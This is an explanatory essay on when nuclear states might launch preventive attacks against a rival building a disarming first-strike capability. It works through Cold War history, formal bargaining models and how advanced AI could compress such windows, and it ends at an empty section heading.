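# Preventive Attack Before a Rival Completes a Disarming First-Strike Capability

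## What the window is and who might strike in it

A preventive attack is one that a state makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. Nuclear-armed states normally refrain from attacking each other because the other side could retaliate. If one starts to build a system that could destroy the other's retaliatory forces, the other may have a limited period, called the window, in which an attack on the unfinished system would still work. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether such windows exist, whether states attack in them and what makes them more or less dangerous. The prospect of very capable AI has revived the argument.

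### An example with dates

A hypothetical case shows when the window opens and closes. States A and B each have a few hundred nuclear warheads, some on submarines, some in underground silos and some on trucks that move between hiding places. In year 0, A's government decides to build sensors that can track B's submarines and trucks, missiles accurate enough to hit them and the silos, and interceptors to shoot down any missiles B still launches. Together these systems might disarm B, though none would do so alone.

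| Year | A's program | B's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Design work starts in secret | B knows nothing |
| 2 | Satellite launches, missile tests and radar building sites make the program visible | B can bargain, protect its own forces better, or attack the sites; its power to retaliate is intact |
| 5 | A can find about half of B's launchers on a given day and has its first interceptors | An attack would still set A back by years, and B could still devastate A |
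| 7 | A can find nearly all the launchers, and most interceptors are in place | An attack would delay A only briefly, and A's reply could leave B with a handful of missiles |
| 8 | The system is complete | B's retaliation no longer works |
| 11 | A has not attacked, and B has added decoys, quieter submarines and more launchers | B's retaliation works again |

A is the state ahead and B the state behind. B's window to strike opens in year 2 and closes at about year 7. B cannot disarm A, so it would have to raid the project itself, meaning the radar sites and interceptor fields. B's power to retaliate discourages A from answering that raid with everything it has, but the project is reducing that power, so the window closes somewhat before A finishes. B also has to judge A's progress from intelligence reports that could be wrong by a year or two, so a nervous government might set its own deadline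 at year 5 or even year 4.

B has options other than attack, and the window exists only if they are too slow. If B can add decoys and launchers as fast as A adds sensors, A never reaches the disarming capability expected in year 8. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described several such countermeasures in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Many are cheap, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks.

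The timescale is realistic. Winter-Levy noted that missile defenses take years to develop. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate of three years for Golden Dome, its planned national missile shield. The essay argues that this estimate is optimistic, and that even three years would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

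### Disarming strikes and Kahn's word for them

A first strike is an opening attack on the enemy's nuclear forces and the command system that directs them. A secure second strike is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND research institute, made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay from the years just after Sputnik. He objected to people who saw the technological race as "a problem in matching striking forces" and assumed that deterrence would take care of itself.

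States protect their ability to retaliate in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China put some of their missiles on trucks. An attacker would have to meet a very high standard in every case. Winter-Levy pointed out that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one has probably failed.

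A splendid first strike, or disarming strike, is a first strike so complete that no significant retaliation follows. Writers usually trace the phrase to Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst. The first chapter of his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) has a table of six possible national postures, "roughly in order of increasing ability to wage general war." The first is an internal police force plus "World Government," and the last is "Dreams." "'Splendid' First Strike and no Limited War Capability" is fifth.

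Kahn himself put "Splendid" in quotation marks. He may have picked the word up from colleagues or meant it with some irony, and the table does not show who used it first. He also left this posture out of the four that he planned to spend most of the book on. The most ambitious of those four was a "Credible First Strike Capability," which is a lesser capability because a state might credibly threaten to strike first while still expecting to suffer for it. The splendid version did enter official analysis. *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, a Pentagon-archived study, describes RAND planning games in which American objectives ranged from a purely punitive second-strike force to a "splendid" first-strike capability, with the word still in quotation marks.

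Present-day usage varies a little. Lalwani kept the phrase for the destruction of a rival's entire arsenal, and listed two other ways to defeat retaliation: disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and building missile defenses good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. An actual attempt would probably combine them. As *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* explains, defenses need only catch the missiles that an initial attack misses, and an attack on command networks might give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for the rest. Only the result matters for the question of windows, so the term here covers any combination of means that leaves the victim unable to retaliate seriously.

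### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of formal theories, distinguishes this from preventive war, which a state starts because it fears a long-term shift in the balance of power.

Preemption and prevention need different conditions. Preemption makes sense only if whoever strikes first gains by it, or at least believes so. Two governments that would both prefer peace can then end up at war because each suspects the other is about to attack. Kahn called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack." John Wohlstetter (2010) quotes the phrase in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings, alongside Kahn's warnings about forces that look trigger-happy. Prevention can occur even without a first-mover advantage. The rival may be peaceful now, but it will be stronger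 later and cannot bind itself now to keep a bargain then, which theorists call a commitment problem.

According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, officials and many analysts had confused preemption, "which is not controversial," with prevention, which is controversial.

The two decisions also involve different kinds of uncertainty. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, distinguishes not knowing what an enemy intends from not knowing how an unsettled future will turn out. The first kind dominates when a threat is imminent, and a well-placed spy can sometimes resolve it. A government considering prevention faces the second kind, and no spy can report a decision that the rival's leaders have yet to make. The study treats Israel's choice in 1967 as relatively easy, since the threat seemed nearly certain and the advantage of moving first was large, but it calls such situations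 extremely rare. B's government in the invented example is far less certain, because it would be starting a war over what A might do with a weapon that A does not yet have.

International law makes the same distinction. The traditional rule permits anticipatory self-defense only against an attack that is imminent and certain or nearly so, and the University of Illinois glossary *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* accordingly classes preventive war as a violation. Some legal scholars have proposed a looser test under which a closing window could justify an attack, so that a state could strike when it is about to lose the ability to forestall a threat, even if the threat itself is still distant. *Striking First* illustrates this test with Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and reports that no such proposal had won widespread acceptance.

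### The two windows

The state that is ahead also has a window in which it might attack. In the example, it runs from year 8, when A can disarm B, to about year 11, when B's decoys and new submarines have restored its ability to retaliate. A knows B will use those years to recover. If A's leaders think they will one day have to fight B, or just that they would be safer with B disarmed, they have a reason to attack before the window closes. This would also be a preventive attack, because B is not about to strike.

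B, the state behind, would be attacking a project and would succeed if it wrecked enough of it to gain several years, while A would be attacking an arsenal, where partial success could be a catastrophe. According to *Striking First*, "under any but the most desperate circumstances," a state launching a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed opponent must at least be able to destroy all of its weapons. B doesn't face that requirement, but it would have to be badly frightened to attack, because it would be starting a war with an opponent whose nuclear forces are untouched. Kahn advised the stronger side not to frighten an enemy that much, lest it conclude "better a fearful end than an endless fear."

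A state that is ahead can also find its window early in a rivalry, before the other side has many survivable weapons. In 1994 The American Prospect published an account of a 1961 briefing on nuclear war at which President Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage that a "preemptive attack" would do to the Soviet Union. He also asked how the results had changed since such studies began in 1957, and what would happen if the United States launched a strike in the winter of 1962. These questions don't show that he planned to attack, but a state that is ahead needs such answers to know whether its advantage is growing or fading. The term "preemptive attack" also shows how loosely people use these words, because an attack on a date chosen well in advance, with no sign that the enemy was about to strike, would be preventive.

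The windows can overlap, and then each makes the other worse. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a counterfactual in which the United States acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear-powered submarine in service. Washington would have been tempted to strike before Moscow diversified its forces. Moscow would have had a preventive motive to strike before Washington used its advantage, and a preemptive one as well once it suspected that an American attack was close. These motives would have eliminated crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation.

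Later sections sort cases by which window each one shows, because evidence about one window does not carry over well to the other. A leading state may decline to strike simply because it doubts that it can find all of its rival's submarines, and little can be inferred from that about what a cornered, trailing state would do.

### Why advanced AI revived the question

Cold War technology advanced slowly enough for rivals to adapt. Accurate missiles, multiple warheads and better sensors arrived piece by piece, and the other side could usually hide, harden or multiply its forces before any combination of them became decisive. AI might remove that delay. If machines could do most of the work of military research, the leading state might make decades of progress in a few years, while its rival was still preparing for the previous generation of weapons. The leader could then gain a decisive strategic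 advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and to keep that position. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns that if the United States or China believed the other was close to superintelligence, it might fear subjugation, and that great powers under such threats have "sometimes lashed out in preventive wars." A much-discussed proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would turn this fear into deterrence by having states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* bases its version of the argument on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence.

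AI would shorten the time in the table between the start of the program and year 8, though probably not evenly, because design can speed up far more than construction. Interceptors still need factories and launch sites, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If research becomes fast and building stays slow, the state that is behind still gets a period of warning, but it may become alarmed earlier, when its rival starts training the AI in a data center rather than when a radar site appears. It would then be considering an attack on a general-purpose technology years before anyone knew whether that technology would produce a disarming weapon.

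The state ahead in AI might also strike, to protect its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They judge preventive war to be unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If they are right, the attention given to sabotage by the weaker side may be somewhat misplaced.

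### What evidence exists

No nuclear state with a secure second strike has ever faced a rival with a completed disarming capability, so precedent can't settle these questions. The closest known case may be the American hunt for Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy, drawing on work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, told 80,000 Hours that Soviet commanders were somewhat slow to adapt and that the US Navy tracked their submarines better than people commonly acknowledge, but "never to the extent that you could pull off a splendid first strike."

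The evidence is therefore indirect. Formal models show when a rational government would attack before a shift in power, given assumptions about what it knows and what it can promise. The historical record includes attacks on rivals that were growing stronger, mostly rivals without nuclear weapons, and several nuclear rivalries in which the side with the advantage did not attack. Missile defense programs are the closest precedent for the situation of the state that is behind, because they are visible and slow and directly threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, but none has reached the equivalent of year 8. Technical studies estimate how many weapons would survive an attack. In experiments and war games, people make the decision without facing its risks. The evidence on AI is mostly expert judgment, including *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage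 and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The models come first below because they specify what the other kinds of evidence would have to show.

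## Models of why a state would fight before power shifts

War destroys things that both sides value, so however a war ends, the two governments would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand. This is true even when both expect to gain more from war than they lose. Wars between sensible governments are therefore harder to explain than they look. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that an explanation has to show what kept the two sides from finding a deal, not just that one of them stood to gain from war or that no world government could stop it.

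### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. Call A's share x, which leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B. A then expects p − c_A from a war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. A would take any share above p − c_A rather than fight, and B would let A have any share below p + c_B. The deals that suit both better than war form the bargaining range:

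p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their two costs of war added together, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon illustrates this with two people who have $100 to divide and can either agree on a split or pay $20 each to fight over it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each ($50 minus the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

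Fearon measures these costs relative to the stakes. A war over a barren island has high costs in this sense even if few people die, because there is little to win. Likewise, a government that believes its independence is at stake will give less weight to the loss of a city than it would in a border dispute. Greater fear of subjugation therefore narrows the bargaining range.

The result assumes that A has some true probability of winning, even if nobody knows it exactly, and that neither government likes gambling so much that it prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a half share. It also assumes that the parties can divide the thing in dispute. Fearon thought dividing it was seldom the real obstacle, since governments can add money or concessions on other matters. He mentions Mafia families that apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. *War as a Commitment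 Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that even if nobody can split the prize, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the damage, but nobody could make the loser accept the draw.

Two obstacles to a deal remain. One is private information. If each of Fearon's two people is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. They can't settle this by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate or conceal. Before their war with Russia in 1904, Japan's commanders had a much better picture of the two armies than the Russians did, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal but at least one would have a reason to break it later. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both obstacles to a race for superintelligence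 and treats commitment as the more important.

### When striking first pays

Fearon's simplest commitment problem involves two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a bargain to live in peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because someone who is shot in the back can't punish the other for cheating.

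States face the same problem if the side that attacks first has better odds. Let A win with probability p_f when it strikes first and p_s when B does. A now holds back only if its share exceeds p_f − c_A, and B holds back only if A's share is below p_s + c_B. No share meets both conditions when

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Suppose A's chance of winning is p_f = 0.8 if it strikes first and p_s = 0.3 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1. A will stay at peace only if it gets more than 0.7 of what is in dispute, but B will concede less than 0.4. The first-strike advantage of 0.5 exceeds the combined costs of 0.2, so one of them attacks. If war costs each side 0.3 instead, A will accept anything above 0.5 and B will concede anything below 0.6, so a division between those values can keep the peace.

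Fearon doubted that the condition often holds in full. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War* also treats wars of this kind as uncommon. A smaller first-strike advantage still narrows the bargaining range. In the peaceful version of the example, it shrinks the range from six tenths of the stake to one tenth, so a modest misjudgment by either side could lead to war.

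Nuclear retaliation raises the costs of war, the right-hand side of the condition. If each side expects to lose its main cities in any war, the costs exceed the value of nearly anything in dispute, which puts them above 1 on this scale. The difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so no first-strike advantage can then close the bargaining range. Peace holds even between governments with no trust in each other, provided that neither can escape retaliation by striking first.

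A disarming capability would let A escape retaliation. A's costs of war would fall toward zero, and its probability of winning after the shift, p_f, would rise toward 1. (Fearon, in a chapter of the 2025 RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that even AI could bring this about reliably.) B's costs would remain high because A could still devastate it if it attacked, so B would concede almost anything to avoid a war. A bargaining range would therefore still exist, but every deal in it would favor A, and the likely result would be B's submission. B can foresee this while A is still building the capability, which gives B a reason to attack early.

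### The preventive-war condition

In Fearon's model of preventive war, bargaining repeats over an unlimited number of periods, which can stand for years. Each year A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p_1 this year, then rises to p_2 next year and stays there. Both governments value next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, so a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today.

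If B fights this year, it can expect

(1 − p_1)/(1 − δ) − c_B

If B waits, A will use its greater strength next year to demand as much as B would give up without a fight, which works out at x_2 = p_2 + c_B(1 − δ). All A can do to prevent an attack is to be generous now. The most generous offer is to let B have everything this year, so peace is worth at most

1 + δ(1 − x_2)/(1 − δ)

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Substituting for x_2, multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and canceling leaves Fearon's condition:

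δp_2 − p_1 > c_B(1 − δ)²

Suppose that A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and war costs B the equivalent of one year of the whole stake. Measured in years of the whole stake, fighting now is worth 6 to B and peace is worth at most 1.9, so B attacks even if A offers it the whole stake for the first year. B would accept that offer if A's chance were going to rise only to 0.34.

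In this version war is cheap for governments that look far ahead, because they pay for it once and collect the winnings forever. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of what the two sides are fighting over. He also lets B, the declining side, make the offers, which gives it the better of the bargaining. Let A's chance of winning rise from p to p + Δ. By fighting now, B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If it waits, it must in future leave A at least what A could win by force, (p + Δ)(1 − d), and it keeps the rest. When both governments care about the distant future almost as much as the present, one good year hardly matters, and B attacks if

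(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

The terms in p cancel, leaving Δ(1 − d) > d. If the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and war destroys a fifth of the stake, B gets 0.56 a year by fighting and 0.36 by waiting, so it attacks. If war destroys two fifths, B gets 0.42 by fighting and 0.52 by waiting, so it waits.

Since Δ can't be larger than 1, the condition can't be met once war destroys half or more of what is at stake. Taken literally, this means that no shift in power could justify a preventive war that was sure to go nuclear. But B might hope that A would answer a raid on a few radar sites with a similarly limited strike. B would then estimate a much lower d, and the calculation could favor attack. Much therefore depends on B's guess about how A would respond, which has more to do with A's leaders than with its weapons.

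Fearon stresses that B, the declining state in these models, may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. In 1914, Austrian and German leaders worried about what a more powerful Russia would do in the Balkans, even if it never invaded Austria or Germany. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise once it was stronger.

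The condition applies to both windows described earlier, because it concerns whichever side expects its odds to worsen. In A's window, B is the side that can't credibly promise to accept its old share after it recovers.

### Why size and speed matter

Powell found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict, including civil wars and coups. A side that is weak now but will be strong later has to offer its currently stronger opponent enough to prevent a fight. It can hand over what exists today but can only promise the rest, and it will break any promise that leaves it with less than it could take by force. Fighting breaks out when the shift in power within one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. First-strike advantages fit the same pattern, because a government that talks instead of attacking gives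 its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in the opponent's favor.

A slower shift gives A more time to make concessions to B. The table uses Powell's assumption about losses from war, with invented numbers. War destroys a fifth of the stake, A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and A lets B keep everything until the rise is complete. Amounts are in years' worth of the whole stake.

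| How fast A's chance rises | Value of next year relative to this year | B's gain from fighting now | Most B can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.2 | B attacks |
| Over five years | 0.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 | B waits |
| Over five years | 0.98 | 28.0 | 21.1 | B attacks |

In the second row, five years of concessions are enough to compensate B for its later weakness. A technology that compressed five years of military progress into one would move B to the first row, even though A would end up no stronger than under the slower shift. In the third row, B cares so much about the distant future that five years of concessions can't make up for permanent weakness. A slower shift therefore reduces the risk of war but doesn't eliminate it. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) shows more generally that slow, persistent shifts can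 cause war, and that the war may start only after a delay.

A sudden jump in power can also lead to war. Powell discusses territory that brings military power. If each slice of land that B gives up strengthens A only slightly, the two sides can settle through a long series of small concessions. But giving up a mountain pass would make A much stronger at once, so B may fight to keep it. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the stake and the side making concessions also has the stronger bargaining position, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war, or a quarter if war destroys a fifth. A disarming system might resemble the pass. Finding half of B's launchers gives A little, since the other half could still destroy A's cities, but finding the last few could let A disarm B.

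### What information can and cannot fix

Both preventive-war models assume that the two governments know each other's strength, aims and expected losses from war. Even if B had complete blueprints of A's system and knew that A's leaders wanted peace, it would still have to consider what they would demand once A was stronger. Inspections of what A has now would not solve this problem, because it arises from the power A will have later.

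Better information can even lead to war, as in Powell's example of Britain in 1939. British leaders had been unsure for years how far Hitler meant to go, and they kept making concessions, hoping to satisfy him. They went to war after they became confident that satisfying him would take more than they were willing to give. Secrecy raises a separate difficulty because threats should deter a fully visible build-up before it starts, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

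Limiting A's future strength addresses the problem directly. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) begins with a two-period version of the usual model, in which patient governments fight if the rising side's chance of winning would more than double. When they can bargain over weapons and troop positions as well as territory, they no longer fight, however large or fast the expected shift. A rising state that gives up some of its future strength no longer needs its rival's trust. States sometimes bargain this way. France pulled its troops back 10 kilometers from the German border on July 30, 1914, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles.

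The French withdrawal didn't prevent the war. Chadefaux lists several reasons a state might lose too much from a bargain over power, including third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of trading one kind of capability for another. Third parties would be a problem if A also wanted its missile shield against a country other than B. A would find it even harder to give up a general-purpose technology, because it would lose civilian benefits as well as military ones.

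### The cost of deterring forever

Powell's second mechanism requires no shift in power. Most models count the damage done by war but ignore the expense of the forces that prevent it. If each side has to spend part of its resources every year to deter the other, a state that destroyed its rival could end that spending. If the governments are patient, at least one of them prefers war when the fraction of their combined resources that war destroys is smaller than the fraction they jointly spend on deterrence plus an allowance for the risk of letting the other side move first. For example, if each spends a tenth of the combined total, deterrence takes 20 percent, so at least one prefers a war that destroys 15 percent even without that allowance.

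President Eisenhower considered preventive war in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter a Soviet Union with a large nuclear force, but he worried that paying indefinitely for the readiness this required would lead either to war or to some kind of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate."

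The mechanism fits the side that could hope to eliminate its rival. In the running example, that side is A once its system is complete and it faces years of expensive searching for B's new submarines and decoys. B can't escape the cost of defending itself by raiding a radar site, because A would rebuild it. That cost may also be fairly low if decoys are as cheap as Lalwani and Winter-Levy suggest, which gives B a reason to keep adapting.

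### Strike or wait, an illustration

The state behind faces a narrower question than the one in Fearon's model. It can't win everything by attacking. It can only hope to stop a project, at the risk of retaliation. A rough sum shows what it would have to weigh. B strikes if

(chance that A finishes and uses its advantage) × (chance that the strike stops it) × (value of independence)

is greater than

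(chance of retaliation) × (damage from retaliation).

The numbers in this example are invented. B estimates a 0.5 chance that A will finish and use its advantage, and a 0.6 chance that a strike would stop it. B values its independence at 100. It also estimates a 0.4 chance of retaliation, which would do damage of 100. The expected benefit of striking is 30 and the expected damage from retaliation is 40, so B waits. If new intelligence raises B's estimate of the first probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected benefit rises to 48 and B attacks, even though neither side has fired a shot or changed its forces.

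The first two numbers also tend to move in opposite directions as A's project advances. In year 2 of the running example, B might put them at 0.3 and 0.8, because A could still give up and the sites would be easy to wreck, which gives 24. In year 7 they might be 0.9 and 0.2, which gives 18. Neither result reaches 40, so an attack that is feasible for five years might be worthwhile in only one or two of them, or in none.

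Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss whether states would fight preventively over AI, and most of their considerations correspond to a term in the sum. Policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction will set the first number close to zero. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's program, which lowers the second number. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which raises the expected cost. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if the rival's AI was evidently improving itself very quickly. Evidence of such rapid improvement would raise the first number abruptly, perhaps before B had time to check the evidence.

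The calculation compares striking now with never striking, although B could usually wait another year and learn more. It assumes that a strike either stops A or fails, but the most likely result is a delay, which helps B little unless B uses the time to hide its weapons or build more. It also leaves out anything A might offer in exchange for restraint.

A failed strike may also change A's intentions. Suppose A would certainly finish the system and use it after a failed strike. In the case where the first number is 0.8, B expects to lose 80 by waiting. Striking now has the same expected loss, 40 from retaliation and 40 from the four-in-ten chance that the strike fails, so B no longer has a reason to prefer it.

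The values B assigns to the outcomes matter at least as much as the odds. If B rates the damage from retaliation above 150, it should wait even when it is certain that A will finish and use its advantage, because the expected damage then exceeds 60, the most this strike could save. A government that considers the destruction of its cities much worse than the loss of its independence would not attack on any of these numbers. Some governments or leaders might consider the loss of independence worse.

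### What the models assume

These calculations all assume that a state has a single set of interests. Powell drops that assumption and imagines a ruling faction that is more likely to keep power if it fights and wins than if it settles. The faction may choose war even when the country as a whole would do better with a settlement, because the opposition can't promise to share the benefits of peace fairly if it takes over. It also seems possible that leaders would avoid a war that would serve the country because losing it would end their careers.

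The models also assume that governments know the odds. Fearon noticed that real governments don't seem to reason about the odds as the models require. If leaders updated their estimates sensibly, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes persuade them that the rival is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no crisis in which this had clearly happened, although leaders often revise their opinion of a rival's willingness to fight. The odds are even harder to judge for an unfinished disarming system, because neither side has seen one work.

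The models also assume that states never change what they want, which lets Fearon show that the commitment problem doesn't depend on ambition or hatred. In reality, a new government in A might abandon the project, or B's public might come to see life under A's dominance as tolerable. Either change would weaken the case for attacking.

The models can establish that large, fast shifts in power and low expected costs of war make attack more attractive, and that arrangements limiting the shift make it less attractive. They can't show how often states in this position attack. Even in the case of 1914, Fearon thought that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war but probably didn't cause the war by itself.

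## Models of secret build-ups and threats made in advance

A chooses whether to build a disarming system, and it can take B's likely response into account. The bargaining models leave out this choice and treat A's growing strength as something that happens on its own, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, added the choice to a model of preventive war. They found that peace lasts when B can see everything A builds, but that B may otherwise attack A even when A has built nothing.

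### A build-up that B can see

In the basic version, A decides this year whether to pay a cost k for weapons that will be ready next year. Before they are ready, B either offers A a share of what they are disputing or attacks. An attack eliminates the new weapons but leaves A as strong as before, so it is more like a raid on a weapons project than the winner-takes-all war in Fearon's model.

Let g be the extra share A could demand next year if it had the weapons, discounted for the delay. Let k be the cost of the weapons and c the value that a war would destroy. If g is below k, the weapons cost more than they bring in, so A doesn't build them. If g is above k but below c, A builds them and B tolerates it, because B would lose more by fighting than by making concessions. If g is above both k and c, B would rather attack than let A finish. If B is also certain to notice the project, A can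 foresee the attack and never starts building, so B has no reason to attack.

Suppose k is 0.1 and c is 0.2, as fractions of the stake. A will go ahead openly with a project that gains it 0.15, but B's threat will deter it from doing the same with one that gains it 0.4.

Inspections are therefore more useful here than in the earlier models, where A's rise is inevitable and knowing what A has today doesn't help B much. When A has to decide to rise, it doesn't benefit from doing so if inspectors can spot the decision in time.

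### A build-up that B might miss

Now let p be the chance that B gets clear evidence of a project while it can still act. Building pays only if B misses it, so A holds back as long as

(1 − p)g ≤ k

With g at 0.4 and k at 0.1, B needs at least a 75 percent chance of detection. Below that, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If A always built, B would always attack, and A would have wasted its money. But if A never built, B would never attack, so A could then build safely.

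Debs and Monteiro prove that both sides act unpredictably. A builds with probability 1/(p + (1 − p)g/c). If B has seen nothing, it leaves A alone with probability k/((1 − p)g) and otherwise attacks. The table applies these formulas to the same invented numbers.

| Chance that B detects a project | Chance that A builds | Chance that B attacks after seeing nothing | Overall chance of war | Share of wars against an A that built nothing |
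|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 67% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the first three rows, better detection makes war less likely and mistaken wars much rarer. However, A builds somewhat more often, because B is more reassured when it finds no evidence and attacks less often in that case. The sudden drop to zero in the last row depends on both governments knowing p, g and k exactly, and real governments wouldn't know which side of the threshold they were on.

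In this model, B never sees evidence of a project that doesn't exist, so every mistaken war starts because B sees no evidence but suspects a project anyway. Real intelligence services sometimes do report projects that don't exist, so the model probably understates the risk of mistaken wars. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### Why more effective strikes cause more mistakes

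A longer version of the model lets the rivalry continue indefinitely. An attack by B prevents A from building for N years, after which A can try again. The larger N is, the more years of safety B gets from each war.

Debs and Monteiro find that when B's strike is more effective, a larger share of its attacks hit a state that wasn't building. A builds less often because B has more reason to attack. But B attacks without evidence as often as before, because its rate of attack in that case is whatever leaves A undecided about building. That rate depends on what the weapons cost A and what A gains from them.

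When a strike sets A back longer, a much larger share of B's attacks can come when A isn't building. Suppose that the weapons would add 0.2 to A's yearly share and take 0.45 of one year's whole stake to build, that a war destroys 0.4 of a year's stake, and that each year counts for 0.9 of the one before. Suppose also that B has an even chance of detecting a project. The share of these mistaken attacks is then 42 percent if a strike sets A back two years and 79 percent if it sets A back five years.

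B could instead concede a larger share to A every year in return for A not building. But an attack would also stop A from building, and B would no longer have to make the concessions, so generous terms make attacking more tempting. The bargain can fail even between very patient governments.

B has milder options that the model leaves out. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state shares its interests. The declining state can adopt limited containment short of war, which reduces the rising state's incentive to misrepresent its aims. In the running example, B might add decoys and launchers while it watches what A does.

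### Binding oneself in advance

When the build-up is visible, B's threat to attack keeps the peace because B would prefer to attack if A built. But the prospect of nuclear retaliation by A can raise c above g, just as it outweighed any first-strike advantage in Fearon's model. A can then build openly, and B will do nothing. B would be better off if A believed that B would attack anyway.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analyzed threats of this kind, which the person making them has no wish to carry out, either before or after they fail. Committing to carry out such a threat may still be worthwhile, because a threat that succeeds never has to be fulfilled. His later chapter *The Art of Commitment* contrasts Churchill's promise to fight on the beaches, which nobody thought needed a calculation behind it, with Britain's declaration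 of war over Poland, which was a matter of policy. A threat to raid an unfinished radar network is also a matter of policy.

Suppose B would lose 50 if A finished its system, and 80 if B raided it and A retaliated. B will therefore give in if A starts building, and A knows this. If B can commit itself in advance to a raid, and this deters A nine times in ten, B's expected loss is only 8. With these numbers, the commitment is worthwhile as long as it fails less than five-eighths of the time.

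Schelling compares commitment to a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. If the other driver sees this, he has to yield, because only he can still prevent a crash. Governments can rarely bind themselves so simply, and Schelling thought it remarkable that they have no simple, universal way to do it. They can stake their reputation on a threat, sign a contract with a third party or give the decision to an agent who will be rewarded for carrying out the threat and won't suffer the consequences.

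The rival must also learn of the commitment before it acts. A party that expects a threat can gain by being out of reach when it arrives, or by acting first. The trigger has to be an overt act, even if that makes it somewhat arbitrary. Schelling's examples include punishing people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. B could name a number of deployed interceptors as its trigger. If it named "an intention to disarm us" instead, the two governments could argue about whether A had crossed the line, and both would want to conclude that it hadn't, since nobody gains from carrying out a threat that has already failed.

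### Gradual projects, doubtful rivals and false alarms

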